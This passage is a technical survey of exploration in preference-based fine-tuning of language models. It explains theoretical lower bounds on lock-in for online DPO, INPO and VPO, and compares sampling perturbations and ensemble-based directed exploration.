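**Sampling from the full distribution.** At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the most probable token, so each prompt gets a single response and the learner is back to greedy choice. Temperatures between 0 and 1 have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose the first word decides between a story and a list, and the story's first word has a probability of 1 in 22,000 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, that falls to about 1 in 480 million. Truncated decoding, which excludes unlikely tokens, can reduce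 it to zero. A developer can avoid this by sampling responses for raters at T = 1 while users get low-temperature ones, but this doesn't help a reward model trained on users' reactions.

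## Why small randomness can miss rare good responses

A KL penalty keeps each response's probability above a floor, but that floor is close to zero for a response that the reference policy almost never writes. Recent lower bounds quantify the problem using examples with only two or three possible responses, in which a particular method can fail until the number of comparisons becomes very large.

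### A better response that never comes up

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, studied online DPO, in which the current policy writes both responses in each pair and developers then refit the policy to all the comparisons so far. They proved that for every β below (log 2)/8, or about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which the method can fail throughout the first T comparisons, as long as

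T ≤ ½ × exp(1/(8β))

Failure means that every policy produced along the way has a regularised reward (average reward minus the KL penalty) at least 1/8 below that of the best policy. The probability of failure is at least a constant, about 37 per cent in the proof.

The example has two responses, with rewards of 1 and 1/2. The reference policy writes the better one with probability exp(−1/(8β)), or about once in 518 responses at β = 0.02. Training starts from the reference policy, so the first pair is almost always two copies of the worse response. DPO's loss on such a pair is log 2 for every policy, so all policies fit the data equally well and the method can keep the reference policy. The next pair then comes from the same policy and is just as uninformative. This can continue for 259 pairs at β = 0.02 and for about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

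The proof relies on how the method breaks a tie between its only two options, the reference policy and the best policy, when no evidence favors either. A different tie-breaking rule would have picked the best policy immediately. But real training starts at the reference policy, and a pair of identical responses produces zero gradient, so it would naturally stay there.

The better response isn't rare because of a low score, since the policy never leaves the reference policy. β matters because it determines which rare responses are worth finding. Suppose the reference policy writes a response with probability p, and that response is g points better than the usual one. Always writing it incurs a penalty of β × log(1/p), so the change is worthwhile if

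p > exp(−g/β)

With g = 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy mostly produces other responses if the reference policy produces the good one less than once in 22,000 samples. At β = 0.02, it would adopt a response as rare as one in 5 × 10²¹. Weakening the penalty therefore makes the best policy depend on responses that ordinary sampling has no realistic chance of finding.

Xie and colleagues note that the same lower bound applies to offline DPO and to DPO with comparisons collected in large batches. New comparisons don't help if they keep showing the same response.

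### Small updates in every round

A method that changes its policy a little in every round doesn't necessarily drift towards new responses, as Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They analysed iterative Nash preference optimisation (INPO), which doesn't assume that people's preferences follow a single score. INPO moves its policy in small steps towards one that no other policy beats in direct comparisons, after allowing for the KL penalties.

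In their example, people always prefer A to B and B to C, but are evenly divided between A and C. The reference policy writes A and C with probability exp(−1/(4β)) each, and otherwise writes B. Suppose INPO collects n pairs per round and

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ × exp(1/(4β))

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy up to round T stays at least a fixed distance from the target, and regret grows in proportion to T. With β = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the condition holds for up to about 6,700 pairs. After that many comparisons, there is still at least a 90 per cent chance that the method has learned nothing, because A and C each appear only about once per 268,000 responses. At β = 0.01, even 1.8 billion pairs are too few.

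The mechanism is the same as in online DPO. Every policy fits a pair of two Bs equally well, so the reference policy remains a valid choice in every round. But this example answers part of the objection about having only two policies to choose from, because Nan and colleagues included the intermediate policies that exact small steps would pass through. The method could reach the target through these policies but still doesn't.

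People's preferences are also clearer here. In the DPO example, people choose the better response only 62 per cent of the time, so it could appear once and lose. Here, people always choose A over B, so a policy that always wrote A would win every comparison with one that always wrote B. Its KL penalty would be only 1/4, but these advantages make no difference until A appears.

### When the decisive comparison is missing

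The best response can also disappear when the reference policy produces it often. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example in which the reference policy produces A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. A has a reward of 1, and B and C have a reward of 0.

The learner in this example uses VPO, an optimistic algorithm. Among reward estimates that fit the comparisons well, VPO favours those under which the best policy would greatly outperform a fixed calibration policy. The calibration policy generates A more than half the time. The current policy generates both responses in each comparison.

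There is a 4/9 chance that the first pair doesn't contain A. The data then provide information about the gap between B and C but not about A. To maximize the predicted improvement over a policy that mostly writes A, VPO sets A's score to zero and raises B or C to the highest allowed reward, r_max. The next policy writes A with probability below exp(−r_max/β), so the next pair is very unlikely to contain A.

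Li and Yan proved that, with probability at least 16 per cent, this continues for about ½ × exp(r_max/β) rounds, with a loss of at least 1/2 in each. The result requires r_max/β to be at least 3. For r_max = 1, the formula gives about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 2.6 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. One unlucky pair is enough to cause lock-in in the strict sense.

Optimism is meant to prevent this, but VPO's bonus does not do so here. The bonus reflects uncertainty about how B and C compare with A, and the algorithm responds by sampling B and C. These are then mostly compared with each other or with themselves, so the gap to A stays uncertain.

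Some bonuses don't change the policy. Li and colleagues proved this, under a KL penalty, for a bonus that increases with the highest regularised reward any policy could achieve. The reward model can increase this bonus by raising every score for a prompt equally, which changes neither its fit to the comparisons nor the policy. VPO avoids this problem by subtracting a calibration policy's average reward, but a poor choice of calibration policy can steer samples away from the best response.

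One fix is to take the second response in each pair from the reference policy. In the example above, A would then be the second response a third of the time. Li and Yan showed that this can also fail when the reference policy mostly writes a bad response.

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 10, 8 and 0. The reference policy writes A and B once each in 10,000 responses, and otherwise writes C. The current policy's responses are compared with the reference policy's, which are nearly always C, so both A and B nearly always win. A loses to C about once in 22,000 comparisons and B about once in 3,000, so it takes many comparisons to tell A and B apart. Until one of them loses, the optimistic fit gives both the highest allowed score and the policy writes each half the time. With a small β, the average reward is then about 1 point lower than if the policy always wrote A.

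For these numbers, the theorem covers 10,000 rounds. It guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01 with probability 1/64, so it is weaker than the other lower bounds. The actual shortfall in this example is close to 1 point, but the probability that it lasts all 10,000 rounds is still only about 2 per cent. The difficulty is more general, because comparisons with a poor response give little information about which of two good responses is better. Two draws from the current policy would have compared A with B half the time.

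This limits how much a fixed reference policy can help as a source of randomness. It can restore comparisons with a neglected response that it often generates, while leaving the leading candidates uncompared. The greedy-sampling guarantee assumes that all rewards lie within 1 point of each other, so no response wins almost every comparison and the problem doesn't arise.

### How the guarantees and the lower bounds fit together

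Under greedy sampling, regret provably grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T, whereas in the lower bounds it grows in proportion to T. Nan and colleagues point out that these results are compatible because the logarithmic bound also contains a factor of exp(1/β). The linear growth can last for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β.

Suppose the reference policy writes a better response with probability p, and the learner loses g points per pair until that response first appears. The response takes about 1/(2p) pairs to appear, so the average loss while waiting is

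g/(2p)

The loss while waiting for the better response doesn't depend on T, so a logarithmic term eventually exceeds it in a long enough run. The growth rate is therefore logarithmic however small p is. If p is one in 268,000 and g is 1/2, the loss while waiting is about 67,000 points. A developer who collects only 10,000 comparisons will usually stop before the better response has appeared once, having lost about 5,000 points with no sign of the curve flattening.

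The table compares the numbers of pairs covered by the lower bounds with the exponential factor in the guarantee:

| β | Online DPO can fail for (37% probability) | INPO can fail for (90% probability) | exp(1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 pairs | 3 pairs | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 0.02 | 259 pairs | 6,700 pairs | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 pairs | 1.8 billion pairs | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

The lower bounds are far from the point at which the guarantee becomes useful. Between the two, performance depends mainly on how often the policy and its reference generate the responses that matter. Greedy sampling takes one response from the reference policy, but that makes no difference in the DPO example because the current policy is already the reference policy.

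Logarithmic regret may not require the exponential factor. Li and Yan conjectured that the factor could be removed only if regret grew faster with T. Nan and colleagues have since proved logarithmic regret without the factor in a related setting with general preferences, using an algorithm that searches for informative responses. This suggests that the factor comes from relying on the policy's own samples.

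Values of β this small are realistic. Li and Yan cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best range for InstructGPT. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO at β = 0.0025, where exp(1/(4β)) is about 10⁴³. INPO still raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat instructions, from 35 to 54 per cent after three rounds of 20,000 prompts each.

A lower bound shows that some problems are this hard, but most prompts may be much easier. Llama evidently already wrote better responses often enough for training to reinforce them. We can't tell from the benchmark whether much better responses remained undiscovered. The experiment also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, so many rare responses could never be sampled.

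### What a 3 per cent mixture would change

A simple remedy is to draw a small share of responses uniformly at random. The figures below follow directly from the three-response examples, but they aren't from these papers.

Suppose the system uses its normal policy 97 per cent of the time and otherwise picks A, B or C with equal probability. Each response then has a probability of at least 1 per cent, regardless of its score, β or the reference policy. A comparison of two independent draws includes a neglected response about 2 per cent of the time.

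In the INPO example at β = 0.02, 6,700 pairs drawn with the mixture would include about 130 comparisons of A with B, all won by A. Without the mixture, the expected number is 0.05. The mixture also reduces the chance that A is still missing after 500 pairs to about one in 23,000.

In the example where VPO wrongly gives A a score of zero, 1,000 pairs would include about 20 comparisons between A and another response, and A would win 73 per cent of them. The bonus that keeps A's score down is bounded, whereas the evidence from these comparisons keeps growing, so the score eventually recovers. How soon depends on the bonus's weight in the algorithm. Once the policy has moved to A, the mixture still produces B or C 2 per cent of the time, which loses an average of 0.02 points per response, compared with at least 0.5 under lock-in.

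Where the reference policy mostly writes C, the missing comparison is between A and B. Adding the mixture to the reference policy's draws makes the second response A or B about 2 per cent of the time. Half of those responses match the first one and provide no information, so about one pair in 100 compares A with B. In 1,000 pairs, A would face B about ten times and win about nine.

In all these cases, the wait for the decisive comparison no longer depends on β and falls from an exponentially large number of pairs to 50 or 100. A little undirected randomness is enough for a problem with three possible responses.

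### Why language has no such floor

The calculation depends on only three responses sharing the 3 per cent. With N possible responses, each gets a probability of 0.03/N, so at most 30 responses can each be guaranteed a probability of one in 1,000. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens, so uniform sampling would guarantee each one a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁵². Nearly all these strings would be gibberish, so raters would mostly compare gibberish with ordinary answers.

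If a response has probability p on each draw, the chance that it never appears in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Probability of the response | 100 draws | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 22,000 | 99.5% | 63% | 1.1% | under 0.01% |
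| 1 in 268,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 69% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 2.2 million | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 96% | 63% |

The last row gives the lowest possible frequency of a response that the reference policy writes 1 per cent of the time, if β = 0.1 and rewards span 1 point. A million draws would probably miss a response that rare. A 95 per cent chance of seeing a response with frequency p at least once requires about 3/p draws, and measuring its reward requires more.

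These draws must also be for the same prompt for the reward model to learn about one exact response. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses at once, and a response with a probability of 1 per cent would still be missing from a set of nine 91 per cent of the time. In practice, developers rely on the reward model to generalise from similar responses given to other prompts.

It is then more useful to let p be the probability of a kind of response, such as a story in answer to a science question, and to count draws across all the relevant prompts. If 30 kinds of response shared a 3 per cent mixture equally, each would have a probability of one in 1,000, and 10,000 draws would almost certainly include all of them. But developers would have to know which kinds to include and be able to write good examples of each.

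Xie and colleagues use a quantity called coverability, C, that helps to show when a small mixture could work. Each sampling distribution has a worst-case ratio, which is the largest value, over all candidate policies and responses, of the policy's probability for the response divided by the distribution's. C is the smallest worst-case ratio that any sampling distribution can achieve. In the two-response example, C is at most 2, because a uniform distribution gives each response a probability of one half. Online DPO can still take exponentially long there, because it doesn't sample from that distribution.

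Suppose developers take a share m of all responses from the best such distribution. Anything that the best policy does with probability q then appears with probability at least

m × q/C

With a 3 per cent mixture and C = 100, a behaviour that the best policy always shows would appear on average at least three times in 10,000 responses, and the chance of missing it entirely would be at most 5 per cent. C can be as large as the number of possible responses, but it can be far smaller when the candidate policies resemble one another or spread their probability widely. The definition guarantees only that a suitable distribution exists, so developers would still have to find it.

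## Ways to perturb sampled outputs

A small share of random responses can break lock-in only if the kind of response the policy has abandoned is likely enough to appear among them. Developers can raise the temperature, change the prompt, add noise to the model's weights, or include responses from older policies and other models. These methods differ greatly in how likely they make an abandoned response.

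### Higher temperature

Suppose that at every step the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the unlikely token's probability to about 4.5 per cent. The probability of a response that needs five such tokens then rises 1,800-fold, from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 5.6 million, but a developer who collects a million responses will still probably never see that response.

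Even this figure is too generous, because the temperature also disturbs the tokens that were fine as they were. Suppose the response has 200 tokens, and the other 195 should be the usual ones:

| Temperature | Unlikely token | Five unlikely tokens where needed | Unwanted tokens among the other 195 | Whole response exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 2 | 1 in 71 billion |
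| 1.5 | 4.5% | 1 in 5.6 million | 9 | 1 in 42 billion |
| 2 | 9.1% | 1 in 157,000 | 18 | 1 in 20 trillion |

At temperature 1.5, the whole response is less than twice as likely as at 1, and at 2 it is less likely than at 1. The problem is less severe in real text, since many unexpected tokens are harmless synonyms, but most of the added probability still goes to the usual answer with odd words scattered through it. A gap in reward usually concerns a whole approach, such as telling a story instead of giving a list. Changing the approach means changing many tokens together, but temperature perturbs each token separately.

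Garbled variants also make poor comparisons. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) derives two conditions for an informative pair: the responses should be close in quality, and they should differ in how they affect the model's parameters. A garbled answer loses to a clean one almost every time, so the reward model learns little beyond the fact that people dislike garbled text.

Temperature works much better when a single token decides the approach. If the first word of a story has a probability of 1 in 22,000, a temperature of 1.5 raises it to about 1 in 800, and the model can write the rest of the story at a temperature of 1. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) applies this idea by having the model write a short statement of its intent before the response, with a separate temperature for each. In preference tuning with DPO, a higher temperature for the intent than for the response gave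 more reward at the same level of diversity, by over 25 per cent at some levels. On another benchmark, the separate temperatures made no difference.

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, tested how sampling temperature affects preference data. They sampled four responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 60,000 prompts, had a reward model pick the best and worst, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The average reward of the sampled responses fell from −9.44 at a temperature of 1 to −10.56 at 2 and −10.77 at 3. The trained models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 26.9, 26.8 and 26.2 per cent, and their average score on eight other benchmarks fell from 60.2 to 58.8. The higher temperatures brought no measurable benefit and did slight harm.

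Smaller increases in temperature can help for other reasons. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that temperature had little effect on the average reward of sampled responses but widened the gap between the better and worse responses in a pair. At low temperatures, the two were too similar to learn much from. But the gap can widen because the worse response gets worse, so a wider gap isn't evidence of new good responses. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, *T1* (2025) reports that training at a temperature of 1 or below often collapsed after a few steps, while 1.2 worked better and much higher values did harm. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) found a similar limit on difficult problems. Some higher temperatures gave lower accuracy than standard DPO on a single sample but higher accuracy when the model had many attempts, while temperatures that were too high gave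 lower accuracy even with many attempts.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Developers often limit the damage from randomness by truncation, which means sampling only from the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Truncation improves quality by moving probability back to the likely tokens, but it can make an abandoned response impossible to sample. In the two-token example, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 removes the unlikely token because the other one reaches 0.9 by itself, even at a temperature of 2 if the temperature is applied first. The response that needs five unlikely tokens then has a probability of zero, so collecting more samples can't produce it.

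Such settings are common in preference data collection. Li and Khashabi used a temperature of 0.7 with p = 0.9 as their default. To check whether truncation excludes a particular response, developers can run its text through the model and see whether any token falls outside the cut-off.

### Varying the prompt

A developer who wants stories in the data can ask the policy for them. If one response in 100 comes from a prompt with an added instruction to tell a story, about 1 per cent of all responses will be stories, however badly the reward model scores them. The locked-in policy in the sky example writes one story in 530,000 responses. Developers have to remove the added instruction before people compare the responses and before fitting the reward model, because otherwise the scores would apply to a different request.

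The weakness is that developers must think of the missing approach. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) instead had the model propose approaches. In one version, the model draws up a tree of the decisions a problem involves and picks several different paths through it. It then writes one full answer for each path, with the path as a hidden instruction.

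The tree method was tested on 1,833 programming problems that a model with 4 billion parameters had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, ordinary sampling solved 42 problems, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 solved 60, and the tree method solved 155. Even at the higher temperature, ordinary sampling would have needed about 26 samples per problem to match the tree method.

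The advantage persisted after training. Gurung and colleagues trained the model on its own correct answers and gave it 64 attempts at difficult problems from two other benchmarks. It solved 15.5 per cent after training on answers from the tree method, 8.0 per cent after high-temperature answers, and 5.2 per cent after ordinary ones. It solved 12.8 per cent after training only on *incorrect* answers from the tree method, so the variety of approaches accounts for much of the gain.

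Temperature did better in the second task, planning the next passage of a story. At the lowest quality threshold, at least one of 16 high-temperature plans succeeded for 5,326 of 6,295 passages, compared with 2,775 for the tree method. But models trained on the high-temperature plans did worse than those trained on the varied approaches.

Li and Khashabi also tried a cruder method, repeatedly prompting the model for a response different from its earlier ones. These responses scored −10.75 on average, about as low as those at a temperature of 3, and the model's win rate fell from 24.4 per cent before training to 21.4 per cent after it. Choosing an approach and then writing a good answer to the original question seems to work better than asking for something different. Neither method guarantees that the model will propose the approach it has abandoned, and Gurung and colleagues tested theirs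 with automatic measures of success instead of human comparisons.

### Noise in the weights

Perturbing the model's weights is another way to change its approach consistently. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, added a small random number to each weight in a chosen set and kept the altered weights fixed while the model wrote whole responses. Every token then comes from the same slightly altered model, so its departures from the usual text tend to be consistent with each other. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) notes that parameter noise has matched or beaten noise added to individual actions in continuous control tasks, though few researchers had tried it in reinforcement learning for language models.

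Bai, Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Raising the training temperature above 1.5 made results worse. On AIME 2024, a competition with long solutions, the model trained with weight noise solved 81.6 per cent of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 72.7 per cent for the model trained at the best temperature. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is fewer than three problems. On a test with shorter solutions, the two methods performed almost equally well.

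The noise reduces reliability. For one smaller model, it lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 33.8 to 31.9 per cent and raised the success rate over 256 attempts from 72.0 to 72.5 per cent. A model trained with noise solved, at least once, some problems that the original model had failed in all 300 attempts, usually by an approach that did not appear in those attempts.

Weight noise doesn't guarantee any particular response a minimum probability, and nobody knows in advance which responses it will make more likely. Suppose it shifts the log-odds of a story by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 3. Averaged over very many noisy copies of the locked-in policy, stories would become about 90 times more common, or roughly one in 6,000 responses. But about half of those stories would come from the one copy in 740 with the largest upward shift, so a developer with ten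 copies would usually see a much lower rate.

### Older policies and blends

An older policy is a good source of abandoned responses if it predates the error. In the sky example, the reference policy produces stories one time in ten, and the first policy trained on the wrong score has already stopped producing them. Snapshots from later rounds add little. After ten rounds, drawing equally from the reference policy and its ten successors would give about 0.9 per cent stories, nearly all from the reference policy. Responses drawn from an older policy are only as good as that policy, but the quality of the other responses is unaffected.

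Some methods blend the two policies' logits at every token instead of drawing whole responses from one or the other. This multiplies powers of their probabilities, so a response that is very rare under the current policy stays fairly rare. The frequency of stories can be worked out by treating each answer about the sky as a single token:

| Source of the response | Frequency of a story |
|---|---|
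| Locked-in policy | 1 in 530,000 |
| Pulled slightly back towards the reference policy, as in PILAF with β = 0.1 | 1 in 177,000 |
| Equal blend of both policies' logits | 1 in 2,200 |
| Reference policy | 1 in 10 |

Feng and colleagues designed PILAF to make comparisons more useful for policy training. Half of its pairs come from the current policy. In each of the other pairs, one response comes from a policy pushed slightly further from the reference and one from a policy pulled slightly back toward it. When β is small, the adjustment is too weak to recover a response like the story.

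A fixed source of responses remains useful over many rounds of training. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed a loop in which some responses come from the current policy and the rest from a source that never changes. They found that taking a larger share from the fixed source makes the loop more stable. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time, and β = 0.1 with a fixed reference policy that treats all three equally. By their formula, the policy keeps cycling between the three if all responses come from the current policy, but it can settle if more than about 13 per cent come from a fixed source that produces all three equally often.

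But when people's preferences are consistent, the policy can still concentrate on the top response, no matter how diverse the fixed source is. This concentration is strongest if the reference policy is updated to follow the current one. Chen and colleagues assume that training has access to people's true preferences, so the top response is the best one and lock-in can't occur. If the scores could be wrong, a fixed source that writes stories would supply evidence against them in every round, even if the policy wrote no stories.

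### Responses from other models

Other models can supply good responses that no version of the policy would write. Li and Khashabi mixed equal numbers of pairs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from a pool of other models. Training on this mixture gave a win rate of 29.4 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for the same total number of the model's own pairs alone and 27.9 per cent for the other models' pairs alone. The equal mixture also did better than the other proportions they tried.

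Training on the model's own responses worked better for mathematics and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, while training on other models' responses worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. Several quite different approaches can be good in the latter two tasks, so a policy can lose more by abandoning one.

The gain from mixing may come as much from better responses as from greater variety. The mixed data had an average reward of −3.39, compared with −9.44 for the model's own samples at a temperature of 1. Keeping only the best 40 per cent of the outside data improved results further.

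How developers pair the responses also matters. If both responses in every pair come from the same source, people never compare the policy's usual approach with an outside alternative, and the reward model has to infer the difference. *AIR* (2025) compared several ways of forming four pairs per instruction, keeping the distribution of reward gaps the same. Pairing one of the model's own responses with each of four outside responses scored highest, 1.38 points above pairs of outside responses and 2.56 above pairs of the model's own.

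### Perturbing what raters see or what users receive

Developers can perturb the responses they collect for comparison without changing what users get. Asghari and colleagues used top-5 sampling to generate responses for comparison, then evaluated the policy with the most probable token at every step. Bai, Wang and colleagues likewise used a noisy model only to generate training responses and updated a clean copy.

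Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such comparisons requires no correction for how the responses were generated, as long as the model can represent people's preferences, because each choice depends only on the two responses shown. Training the policy directly on perturbed samples is different, because the samples come from a distribution other than the policy's own. When Bai, Wang and colleagues reweighted the samples to correct for this, the success rate over 256 attempts rose from 74.3 to 76.9 per cent.

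This separation is impossible when the reward model learns from users' reactions. The form of the randomness then determines which users get worse responses. In the two-token example, a temperature of 1.5 gives every user about nine unlikely tokens in a 200-token response, instead of two. Replacing 3 per cent of responses with whole responses from another source leaves the other 97 per cent unchanged.

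### How samplers compare in practice

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, compared ways of generating both responses in a pair. They ran three rounds of DPO on two sets of prompts, with a reward model in place of human raters, and repeated the later rounds with three random seeds. The same reward model then measured how often each trained policy beat the reference policy on test prompts:

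| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF prompts | Iterative-Prompt prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Current policy, with some pairs from blended logits | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The blend's advantage over the current policy on the second set is within the variation between seeds. Drawing both responses from the reference policy gives the abandoned story the most probability, but it produced the weakest policies on both sets. Drawing only one response from the reference policy did slightly better than using the current policy alone on the first set and slightly worse on the second. It makes the story far more common than the current policy does, but half of the responses come from a weaker model.

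Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B and simulated raters, at β = 0.1. They measured average reward minus the KL penalty. When the policy changed after every batch, PILAF scored −6.42, ordinary sampling −7.11, and sampling one response from the reference policy −8.96. With large batches, PILAF scored −12.30 and ordinary sampling −13.68, while sampling one response from the reference policy scored −12.80, better than ordinary sampling. The reference-policy method also used a different training loss, which makes the effect of its sampling hard to isolate.

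The experiment by Feng and colleagues that came closest to testing lock-in started with a policy they had overfitted to a fixed data set. With ordinary sampling, the policy moved quickly away from the reference policy while its reward gains shrank. With PILAF, training was unsteady at first but ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL divergence. They suggest that PILAF escaped a poor region where ordinary sampling remained. They didn't check whether the starting policy had stopped producing certain good responses, or whether PILAF brought them back.

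None of these methods appears to have been tested directly for its effect on lock-in in a language model. Such a test would start with a reward model that underrates a good kind of response, let the policy stop producing that kind, and then continue the training loop with and without the added randomness. It would measure whether the reward model's score for that kind of response is corrected, because average reward could rise entirely from better versions of what the policy already writes.

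Simulated control tasks provide more direct evidence. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) describe single policies that kept generating similar behaviour for comparison and became trapped in a poor solution. Their method trains several policies on a shared reward model and gives all but the first a bonus for behaving in recognisably different ways. The group escaped where single policies stayed trapped. But a policy receives the bonus only while its estimated reward stays above a set fraction of the first policy's, so the group could still miss a behaviour that the reward model badly underrates. When the researchers replaced the bonus with a separate reward model for each policy, the reward models soon became alike and the group did no better than a single policy.

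## Choosing informative outputs instead of random ones

A developer can also use directed exploration, which means choosing outputs because their reward is uncertain. Raters then spend their time on comparisons that could change the reward model, whereas random perturbations mostly produce pairs whose outcome the model already predicts well. Directed methods need an estimate of uncertainty, though, and an ordinary reward model gives only a score.

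### Measuring what a reward model doesn't know

A common solution is to train a set of reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons and look for pairs of outputs on which their predictions disagree. Suppose half of the ensemble predicts that people will choose a story over a list 90 per cent of the time, and the other half predicts 10 per cent. The average prediction is 50 per cent and the variance is 0.16. For another pair, every model might predict 50 per cent, which gives the same average but a variance of zero. Collecting a few more choices on the first pair would show which half is wrong. Another choice on the second pair would add little, because the models all predict an even split already.

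Thompson sampling instead draws one plausible reward function at random and picks the response that this function ranks first. In the sky example, the story lost three of its four comparisons with the list, so its estimated gap was −1.1 with a standard error of about 1.2. With that much uncertainty, Thompson sampling would rank the story first in about 17 per cent of draws. The KL-regularised policy, which uses only the estimate, writes one story in 530,000 responses at β = 0.1.

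According to *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), exact Thompson sampling is intractable for nearly all reward models of this size, so researchers approximate it. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) used an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input that selects one of many plausible reward functions. The best method in its experiments picked both responses by Thompson sampling. Among methods without uncertainty estimates, the best was Boltzmann exploration, which samples responses at random but favours those with higher estimated rewards. This comparison supports directed exploration, but the language model stayed fixed, so the experiments didn't include the feedback loop that causes lock-in.

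### Choosing two responses out of sixteen

The system that Asghari and colleagues built does include the loop. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes sixteen responses, sampling each token from the five most probable.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward heads predicts, for each of the 120 possible pairs, how likely people are to prefer one response to the other.
3. The rater compares the pair for which these predictions vary most.

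After every 64 prompts, the system updates the reward model, the ensemble and the policy.

A reward head is a small network that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. Each head in the ensemble combines a trained network with a random one that never changes. The random networks make the heads' scores differ until training on comparisons brings them into agreement. All the heads share the same language model, so the ensemble adds less than 5 per cent to the model's nine billion parameters.

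One prompt was to classify the sentiment of a passage about water in food as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Asghari and colleagues chose these pairs with the ensemble's initial weights, before it had learned from any comparisons. The variance then reflects only how differently the random networks score the two texts, so the method at first favours responses that look dissimilar.

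### What the experiment shows about blind and directed variation

Asghari and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated the raters, choosing the winner of each comparison at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. They compared four algorithms: offline, periodic and online RLHF, and the directed version of online RLHF described above. They measured how often each trained policy beat the starting model on 1,000 other prompts.

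The directed version matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000, a more than tenfold saving. The paper also extrapolates to a 1,000-fold saving, predicting that the directed version would gain as much from a million choices as offline RLHF would from a billion. A billion is 5,000 times as many choices as the offline experiment used, and the fitted curves assume that both methods' win rates approach 100 per cent as data accumulate.

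The tenfold saving combines the benefits of continuous updating and informative pairs. Comparing the two online versions separates these benefits. Both sample sixteen responses, but ordinary online RLHF sends the rater two of them at random. This is the closest available test of random against directed variation, and the directed version did better. Asghari and colleagues call the gains from both online learning and directed exploration "enormous", but they show the difference between the two online versions only as win-rate curves, without a separate figure for the labels saved.

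The directed version also used a larger reward head, although Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head didn't help the other algorithms. They also developed and tuned each algorithm separately. The policy also trained on the pair shown to the rater, so a more varied pair could improve the policy directly as well as through the reward model. Neither version added randomness to the policy's own sampling, so the experiment doesn't compare directed choice with a higher temperature or a mixture of policies.

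The system also uses an "affirmative nudge", which adds the same small positive constant to the training signals for both responses in a comparison. When the reward model gives one response a 70 per cent chance of beating another, the signals before the nudge are +0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second. Without the nudge, the win rate of online RLHF eventually collapsed unless the developers lowered the learning rate. Unlike exploration noise, the nudge adds no randomness. It also ignores uncertainty, and because it reinforces only responses the policy has just written, it doesn't help recover those the policy no longer produces.

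### Deciding which prompts need a rater

Directed exploration can also choose the prompts. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) sampled 20 responses per prompt from the current policy and had each reward model in an ensemble vote for the one it scored highest. They sent prompts with widely split votes to the rater, which was also a reward model, and used the ensemble's preference for the rest. In tests on two small language models with up to 30,000 rater labels, this method achieved higher win rates than online DPO for the same number of labels. It also beat an earlier method that used an ensemble to choose responses but not prompts.

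These savings carry a risk of lock-in. If every reward model in the ensemble underrates the same response, their votes agree and the prompt doesn't go to a rater. Singhal and colleagues never train the ensemble on its own labels, because that would gradually corrupt its uncertainty estimates. But they train the policy on those labels, so a shared error can still make the underrated response rarer.

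They also discard pairs they consider too ambiguous, based on the average entropy of the ensemble's predictions. They exclude a pair if every reward model predicts a preference between 29 and 71 per cent. This makes sense when the models have learned that people are divided, but the average entropy is just as high when models predict 50 per cent because they have no relevant data.

### Bonuses for departing from the reference policy

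Unlike choosing among samples, optimism bonuses change what the policy writes. They train the policy as though responses with uncertain rewards were better than the current data suggest. If the optimism is justified, the policy gains reward, and if it isn't, the mistake shows up in the new comparisons.

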